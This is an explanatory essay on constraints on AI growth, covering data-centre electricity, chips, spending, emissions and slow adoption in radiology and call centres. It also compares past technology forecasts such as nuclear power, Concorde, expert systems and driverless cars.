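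Data centres run email, video streaming and banking as well as AI. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes 155 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 to those focused on AI, and projects that AI-focused centres will use 465 by 2030. These totals are uncertain. Another widely used estimate of all data centres' use in 2025 is about 60% higher, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining.

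The IEA's projection assumes a marked slowdown. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but the projected tripling over five years requires growth of only about 25% a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, instead extends the recent trend and projects up to 100 gigawatts for American AI data centres alone by 2030. The IEA's 465 terawatt-hours is an average of 53 gigawatts for the whole world. The gap is partly because data centres rarely run at full capacity, but the IEA also expects bottlenecks to hold back construction.

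The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its fast memory into one AI chip, needs specialised factories that take time to build and staff. The IEA expects the shortage of this fast memory to last at least until the end of 2027. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory prices have risen.

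The delays are longer for power. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a transformer can take up to two years to deliver, connecting a new power plant to the American grid takes five years, and a transmission line takes about ten. A data centre can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company can have the money and the chips but still lack a grid connection.

### Emissions, water and local effects

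Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Ostrovsky, and AI causes only part of that. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double by 2035, when they would make up about 2% of the emissions from electricity generation.

Water use per prompt is small as well, at 0.26 millilitres for Gemini. Google as a whole used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, which Willison calculates is as much as about 40 golf courses use in California's Coachella Valley.

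These shares can hide serious local effects. Data centres take more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in neighbourhoods near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines. One large site can also strain a dry region's water supply, even though the company's total water use may be modest.

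The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in American states with many data centres often rose less than the national average, possibly because higher sales spread the fixed cost of the grid over more customers. But in early 2026 wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

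### Why growth in spending has to slow

A common argument against very long runs of rapid AI progress has three premises:

1. AI has improved largely because developers have used much more computing power every year.
2. More computing power requires more chips, electricity and money.
3. None of these can grow much faster than the economy for long.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It is less certain how much of the models' progress came from this growth, because algorithms also improved over the same period.

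Better chips reduce the need for electricity and money but don't remove it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every 7 months since 2024, while the record for electric power has doubled every 10 months. Even with more efficient chips, the largest sites therefore need more than twice as much power each year.

The limit set by the economy is a matter of arithmetic. Let s₀ be today's spending as a share of output, s₁ a later share, and g the factor by which spending grows each year relative to the economy. Then

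years = log(s₁/s₀) / log g

If spending as a share of economic output doubles every year, it rises from 1% to 5% in about 2.3 years (log 5 / log 2). If the share grows by 25% a year, the same rise takes about seven years.

The United States is already well past 1% of GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This includes centres that have little to do with AI. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026. If American data-centre spending grew at that rate for four years while the economy grew by 5% a year, it would reach about 19% of GDP, roughly the share that all private investment makes up today. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, unless AI makes the economy itself grow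 much faster.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending slowed, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI found in 2024 that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the new computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so spending must have grown about 1.8-fold a year to account for the difference. At these rates, yearly additions would rise nearly 100-fold over five years, but only about 6-fold if spending stopped growing.

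Leading AI companies can grow their computing power faster than the world's total AI computing power for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of that total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking all of it would give them three to five times as much, which is only about one extra year of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

### Checking a forecast from 2024

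In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It measured the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times larger, would probably be possible by 2030. It considered four limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and delays in moving data between chips. It found that electricity was likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production.

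| Expected in 2024 | Built or measured since |
| --- | --- |
| Training runs growing about 4-fold a year | Grok 4 (July 2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | A site of about 1.1 gigawatts, costing $35 billion |
| Production of AI chips rising 30% to 100% a year | New computing power rising about 150% a year, including gains from better chips |
| Investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, if companies chose to make it | Over $400 billion in 2025 by the largest technology companies |

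Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and was trained with about 25 times as much computing power, which matches fourfold growth a year. At that pace, the further 400-fold increase needed to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take until late 2029. The forecast has held up so far, but Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

The supply of chips seems to be growing faster than the forecast required. Analysts count chips in *H100 equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had about 100,000 of these in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026. The 2024 study estimated that one company could assemble enough chips for the largest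 run if the world had about 100 million. Growth of 60% a year would bring the total to 100 million by early 2030, and total capacity recently grew 160% in a year.

The evidence on electricity is less encouraging. One site already falls within the range the study expected by 2030, but only at the bottom. A new Meta site due in early 2028 will start at 1.7 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky. The study's ranking of the limits was partly right, since grid connections do delay projects, but memory and packaging are also holding back construction.

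### Who pays, and what the spending does for output

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle now invest more than the whole world spends on producing oil and gas. Until recently they could pay for this out of their own income, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and investors, who may change their minds quickly. In August, Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth could slow before 2030.

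Some commentators argue that the American economy now depends on this spending. According to Fortune (2025), Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though he doubted that growth would have been close to zero without it. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that Goldman Sachs later estimated that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth that year.

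Imports are the main reason for the gap. GDP counts only what a country produces, and most of the equipment in an American data centre comes from abroad. In November 2026 Furman simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, assuming that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. By the third quarter, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households spend more, brought the effect to about 0.6%.

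In the same model, an end to both booms would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman stresses that this is one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. The result still suggests that the United States could cut back on data centres without a recession, so the government might have less reason to rescue the buildout if investors lost interest.

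Investment in AI already seems to be displacing other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman's figures don't prove that AI caused the fall, but it could have done so by raising interest rates.

### Whether efficiency can remove the limits

The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that its median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. If a task needs a tenth of the energy, the same amount of electricity can run ten times as many.

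Total consumption has risen anyway. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some of the saving. Economists call this a *rebound effect*, or the Jevons paradox if the extra use cancels the whole saving. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they would have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. Cheaper use probably doesn't explain all of that growth, because the models also became more useful.

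In the 2010s, efficiency gains kept data centres' electricity demand growing much more slowly than the use of digital services. Much of the saving came from moving work from inefficient company server rooms into large modern facilities. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies already use such facilities, so they can't make that saving again.

People tend to use AI more as it becomes more efficient. This rebound effect is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will reduce emissions. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI can keep growing within a limited supply of electricity, because the extra use is itself growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

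### Power without a grid connection

Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. For comparison, if data centres' annual electricity use worldwide grew from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours, their average demand would rise by about 59 gigawatts.

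On-site gas could therefore meet a substantial part of the growth, but less than those capacities suggest. An isolated site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so that it can keep running when a turbine fails or demand changes suddenly. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. When the IEA did its analysis, only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

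Flexible demand could free up far more power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with all the cuts made at times of peak demand. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. This is technically difficult because training runs need steady power and customers expect constant service.

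### Progress with less computing power

Better algorithms could also keep improving AI even if computing power grew more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut the price of a fixed capability to about a third each year. If that continued while computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year, the amount of useful computation a developer could do with the same money would still grow about fourfold a year.

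Finding better algorithms takes computing power. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much of it on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models as on the final training of the models they sell. Slower growth in computing power will also slow progress in algorithms if researchers need ever larger experiments to find the next improvement, but the limits on chips and electricity will matter less if they can learn enough from small ones. We can't tell from past growth which is true, because computing power grew at the same time as algorithms improved.

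## What slows a working system on its way into use

Even with enough chips and electricity to run an AI system, firms and public services may take years to put it to use. The spread of a working technology through firms and society is called *diffusion*. The best-known argument that AI will diffuse slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

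"AI as Normal Technology" argues that inventing a model, building products and getting people to depend on them are separate stages, that law and liability delay dangerous uses, and that organisations change slowly however good the technology is. The argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down.

### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the path into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

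| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last steps of fitting a model to a job |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
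| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. For example, social media recommendation systems use increasingly general models, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the software around those models can still be about a million lines long.

Coding agents have weakened that example, since Carlini's team of agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. But a product also has to fit the way people work, and much of the knowledge about how they work is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers must therefore learn it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy rules limit what they can carry from one customer to another. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work directly with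 farmers on pesticide recommendations, which suggests that a better model alone is not enough.

The essay also claims that slow adoption holds back invention, because AI has to learn from real use once it has learned what it can from the internet, as driverless cars did over two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions an objection: an AI system with superhuman coding skills may also have general abilities that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Models have since improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where they can practise against automatic checks without waiting for firms to adopt them. The claim now looks wrong for those fields, but it is more plausible for medicine or economic policy, where learning something new may require experiments on people.

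### Access, use and reliance

The most common objection to this argument is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. For example, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mostly count curious early users. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

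They also distinguish having access to AI from using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. As in Acemoglu's formula, the effect on the economy depends on the share of work affected. The study behind these figures estimated a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. If every American had tried a chatbot but the hours had stayed the same, the productivity gain would not have changed.

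Another of their examples is less convincing. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then dramatically increased the use of reasoning models by selecting the model automatically. Since one product update could remove this barrier, it is not the kind that takes decades to overcome.

Use has also grown very quickly since then. A reader of the follow-up objected that AI companies' revenue was growing at some of the fastest rates ever seen, and Anthropic's revenue has since risen fourteenfold in a year. Revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because customers pay for what they use. But it doesn't show how widely use has spread, since a few heavy users can account for much of it. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost ten times as much AI as the median researcher.

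A company can also pay for AI without relying on it, meaning that people still redo or complete its work. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, which sells AI to call centres. The report found that AI resolves 9% of customer support conversations entirely by itself, while 76% involve both AI and people.

| What is measured | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| People who use AI at all | 40% of American adults, August 2024 |
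| Work time spent with AI | 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours, August 2024 |
| Work that involves AI | 85% of customer support conversations, 2026 |
| Work that AI completes alone | 9% of customer support conversations, 2026 |

The 2024 figures are too old to describe AI use today, and Cresta has a commercial interest in the subject. But the gap between 85% and 9% is so large that it probably reflects a real difference. Anyone who cites only the 85% to show that AI has taken over customer service, or only the 9% to show that it hardly matters there, is leaving out relevant evidence.

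### Law and liability

Adoption is slowest where a mistake can ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model will fail.

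The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had learned partly from the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

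Regulators enforce some of this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. These rules can change, however. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

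Professionals can also get around slow approval by using a chatbot on their own. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their follow-up that this use includes mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors who handed their decisions to a chatbot would also risk malpractice claims and breaches of their professional code.

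The survey is too old to show how doctors use today's much better models. The point about liability is less dated, because a doctor remains responsible for a diagnosis even if the software is usually right. But that point depends on working courts and regulators. A reader in Argentina commented that these institutions are weak or missing in much of the world, so AI may come into use there without the checks they provide.

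### The electric factory

The main precedent for slow change inside organisations is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and pulleys. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the layout unchanged, which gained them little.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power was "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The benefits came when firms redesigned their factories around production lines. Firms also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them. In many industries, they had to work this out by trial and error.

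The IMF (2025) notes that steam-powered machinery and computers once raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, and concludes that we should be wary of extreme predictions.

Factory owners had to buy electric motors and move machinery, while AI runs on computers that firms already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one delay and has probably helped AI spread slightly faster. They think the longer delays remain, especially where many organisations have to change together. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

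#### Whether AI can help install itself

AI might also speed up the reorganisation by reducing the bottlenecks that the argument relies on. An agent can already write software that connects two old databases, or draft a training manual.

Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce a new system. Software and data take 10 of those months, and approvals, negotiations with staff and a trial period take the other 14. If AI makes the software and data work ten times faster, the project takes 15 months. That is a large improvement, but the project would still take 14 months even if the software and data work took no time.

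Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that AI that improves itself would still face limits outside the system, which a better technical design can't remove. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. The concession is sensible because the 14 months in the example could change. A hospital might shorten the trial period if it trusted AI more, or if the consequences of waiting became severe.

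#### Whether competition forces the pace

A firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same reader worried that competition would gradually weaken human control, and that the market would not stop harmful uses when the harm is delayed, hard to trace or profitable for the supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight. Their view is more convincing when the firm bears the consequences of its mistakes than when its customers or the public do.

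Competition can also spread a technology without producing much benefit. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, each has to use it to keep up, but neither is more likely to win and the court has more to read. The follow-up lists legal services and scientific research as fields where this already happens, so fast adoption there is weak evidence of rising productivity.

#### What would count against the argument

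Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't make AI like the technologies before it. But the essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked what evidence could refute them if both fast and slow diffusion count as normal.

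The complaint about the label is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the thesis as almost tautological to anyone who already agrees with it. The narrower claim that there is a long delay between a system performing well and people depending on it is easier to test, and it is the one that matters for judging a capability. Radiology and call centres suggest that the delay varies greatly between occupations.

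### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. Those five years ended in 2021. Ten years after his prediction, the profession still exists, and Narayanan cites projections that it will grow for decades, though these could also turn out to be wrong.

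Hinton made two predictions, one about performance and one about jobs. The evidence on performance is now impressive for at least one task, reading mammograms. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results.

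| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share that appeared between screenings | 19.5% | 26.2% |

Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening without it. With AI, 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer cancers appearing between screenings. For every 100 cancers that appeared between screenings in the group without AI, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. The corresponding numbers in the AI group were 88 and about 363, so 29% more cancers were found at screening. Some of these additional cancers might otherwise have been found only at a later screening, or never have caused harm, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI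 saves lives.

#### Why the job remains

The cancer news site ecancer reported that the trial's interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Without AI, two people read each mammogram. A 44% cut leaves an average of about 1.1 readings per mammogram, so AI replaced most of the second readings while radiologists continued to do the first. The trial is therefore strong evidence for using AI alongside radiologists, but it doesn't show how well AI would do alone.

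Reading mammograms is also only part of what most radiologists do. They read other kinds of scan, advise colleagues, decide which further tests a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If a radiologist spends 20% of the week on mammograms, a 44% cut in that work frees about 9% of the week. A 10% rise in the hospital's total demand for radiology would more than use that up. Demand may well rise, because hospitals can offer more scans when each one takes less of a doctor's time.

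Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. He notes that radiology is growing, but apparently not because radiologists beat AI at any known skill. A list of tasks leaves out responsibility, for example. A hospital needs someone to decide what to do when the scan doesn't match the patient's symptoms, and to answer for that decision.

This doesn't make the job permanently safe. If trials showed that AI alone was as good as AI with a radiologist, and regulators and insurers accepted this, hospitals could remove the first reading as well. This would affect a specialist who reads only mammograms much more than one who does other work too.

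### Call centres

Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots were spreading. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who leave call centres take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

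Employment trends differ by country. The United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and has 2,753,000 now, a fall of 3.7%, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). In the Philippines, SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI* reports that contact centres and related firms added more than 60,000 jobs in 2025, a rise of 4%.

AI may even be helping the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that better language tools could similarly make it easier to trade labour across borders. Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may therefore have moved abroad. Jobs moving abroad can't explain a fall in the worldwide total, but the timing of that fall alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

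#### Why they changed first

Several differences between the two occupations could explain why call centres have changed faster.

| | Radiology | Call centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a typical mistake | Possibly a missed cancer | Usually an annoyed customer or a second call |
| Who answers for it | A licensed doctor | The company |
| Effect of cheaper work on demand | Hospitals can offer more scans | Customers have few reasons to call more often |
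| How employers can cut staff | With difficulty, after years of training | By not replacing people who leave, or by ending a contract |

How soon a job is automated probably depends more on how simple the work is, and how little harm a mistake does, than on the wage. The financial incentive is strong in call centres, where a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI, according to *Where will call center workers go*. But if savings per worker were the main factor, radiology would be automated first, because radiologists earn far more than call centre staff. Within customer service, Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester says in TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers* that the low-paid jobs in retail and food service are going first, because they involve simple questions such as where an order is. Jobs at utilities and manufacturers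 pay better and are harder to automate.

Employers can also shrink a call centre without layoffs, because staff turnover is high and they can cut jobs by hiring less. American job postings in customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above it, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Companies that outsource can cut contractors instead of their own staff. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia wound back an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI, which cut hundreds of jobs without a formal layoff at the bank itself.

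Even in call centres, the change has been gradual. ETV Bharat reports eight straight quarters of decline, so the total fall of 5.3% is less than 3% a year. Some companies dismissed their call centre workers and soon rehired them. In one survey, 82% of consumers preferred human support. Leggett adds that some centres will never reach the predicted levels of automation because their data and procedures are too disorganised. If adoption is slow in a job with simple tasks, mistakes that do little harm and weak protection for staff, it is likely to be slow in most other jobs too.

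### Where slow adoption matters little

An AI company can use a new model long before the rest of the economy because it doesn't have to make a sale, wait for a customer's approval or explain its systems to an outside supplier. Measured at list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI quadrupled between mid-August and October 2026. Checking results and running experiments still take time, but these limits differ from the ones that slow adoption in hospitals. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI can speed up AI research.

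Slow adoption is also little protection against misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that its effects on the labour market have been slow but is much more worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Their case for optimism about misuse rests instead on the argument that society can strengthen its defences.

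Those defences face the same delays as any other technology. A criminal can try a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital that wants to use it to find weaknesses in its own network may first need a budget, a contract and permission to access systems that patients depend on.

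## How earlier technology forecasts went wrong

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated new technologies. Some inventions worked as promised but cost too much or found too few buyers, while others became cheap or capable years before experts expected. Because we know how these cases ended, we can usually tell which criterion the forecasters misjudged.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He repeated the forecast a few days later when radio reporters asked about ordinary fission reactors. Defenders of nuclear power later argued that he meant fusion, then a secret project, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian, finds no evidence of this in his papers.

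The power industry was sceptical from the start. The president of one electricity company called the idea a myth because fuel costs made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers the bill by only a fifth, because customers still pay for the power stations, the wires and the staff.

Nuclear power fell short on the cost of construction. According to a 2008 report by the Congressional Budget Office, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times as much to build as their owners had estimated, even excluding interest. More recently, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion and opened about seven years late. American reactors are reliable, however, and now produce about 90% of the electricity they would if they never stopped, a higher share than any other type of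 power station.

### Concorde

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from January 1976 to October 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It performed as its engineers had predicted, but its manufacturers overestimated demand. Airlines once held options on more than 70 aircraft. In the end only British Airways and Air France flew it, with seven each.

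Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic boom, ruling out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde could still fly ocean routes, but few travellers would pay such high fares to save about four hours.

Low sales greatly increased Concorde's development cost per aircraft. Development cost more than £1 billion, or over £70 million for each of the 14 aircraft in service. If airlines had bought 200, it would have been about £5 million each. Concorde was reliable but failed because of running costs, regulation and weak demand, and each of these problems made the others harder to overcome.

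### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An *expert system* applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. The best-known commercial example of the 1980s was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer Digital Equipment Corporation sold. It saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

Expert systems were hard to maintain. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year as the company's products changed. That is about 12 rules every working day, and a new rule could conflict with any of the old ones. Expert systems were also narrow. XCON could handle only what its rules covered, so each new task needed another set of interviews and another team to maintain the result. The systems were often accurate within their field, but a firm could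 afford one only where a narrow task was worth a great deal.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. After ten years and more than $400 million, it had produced fast machines for running logic programs, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary computers had improved quickly in the meantime, and faster logical reasoning didn't supply the everyday knowledge that conversation and translation require.

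Today's language models have largely overcome the narrowness of earlier systems, but they still cost money to maintain because a firm may have to revise its instructions and tests whenever it changes models.

### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2020, executives at several companies gave precise dates for driverless cars.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Situation at the date given |
| --- | --- | --- |
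| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's system needed constant attention from the driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large-scale driverless ride service in 2021 | No such service; Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | A small service, mainly around Phoenix |
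| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

#### Why rare situations caused delays

Cars could already handle most ordinary miles when these executives spoke, but the executives misjudged reliability. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It then meets one every 1,000 miles, but engineers who solve one kind remove only 0.01% of these encounters. Progress therefore looks fast while engineers work on common situations and slows down when mostly rare ones are left.

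Proving that a driverless car is safe enough is just as slow. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND studied the question in 2016. A company needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless fleet's death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drives 50 million miles a quarter, so its fleet can now cover that distance in less than a year and a half.

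Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. The company said the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. But the regulator pointed to similar incidents in May, so the company had known about the problem for months without fixing it.

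#### Waymo's scale, safety and costs

In 2026 Waymo is a large business. *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), a German survey of the market, reports that Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, with about 4,000 cars and roughly 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day.

Waymo's recent growth is harder to judge. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* reports that the company's official figure rose from 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026 and has barely changed since. But weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Some of the extra miles may have been driven without passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, but that nearly half its miles there carry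 no passenger.

In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The exact percentage is uncertain because such crashes are rare. The study didn't cover freeways, so it provides little evidence about safety there. At the human rate, less than one death would be expected over that distance, so it was also too short to show how often the cars kill people.

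Costs are the weakest part of the case. In summer 2026 Waymo charged about $1.40 a mile and Tesla about $0.81. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it earns about 70 cents for each mile driven. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. That month, Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion, about 45 times that annual revenue. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the service could survive without investors.

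#### Early or wrong

Only some of these forecasts were too early. Predictions of driverless taxis somewhere by 2020 were right, because Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public around Phoenix in October that year. Waymo's own forecast of a million trips a day was far too early. Eight years after making it, the company provides about 7% of that number. Weekly rides doubled in the 11 months to March 2026, and at that pace Waymo would reach a million a day in autumn 2029, but the official figures no longer show that growth.

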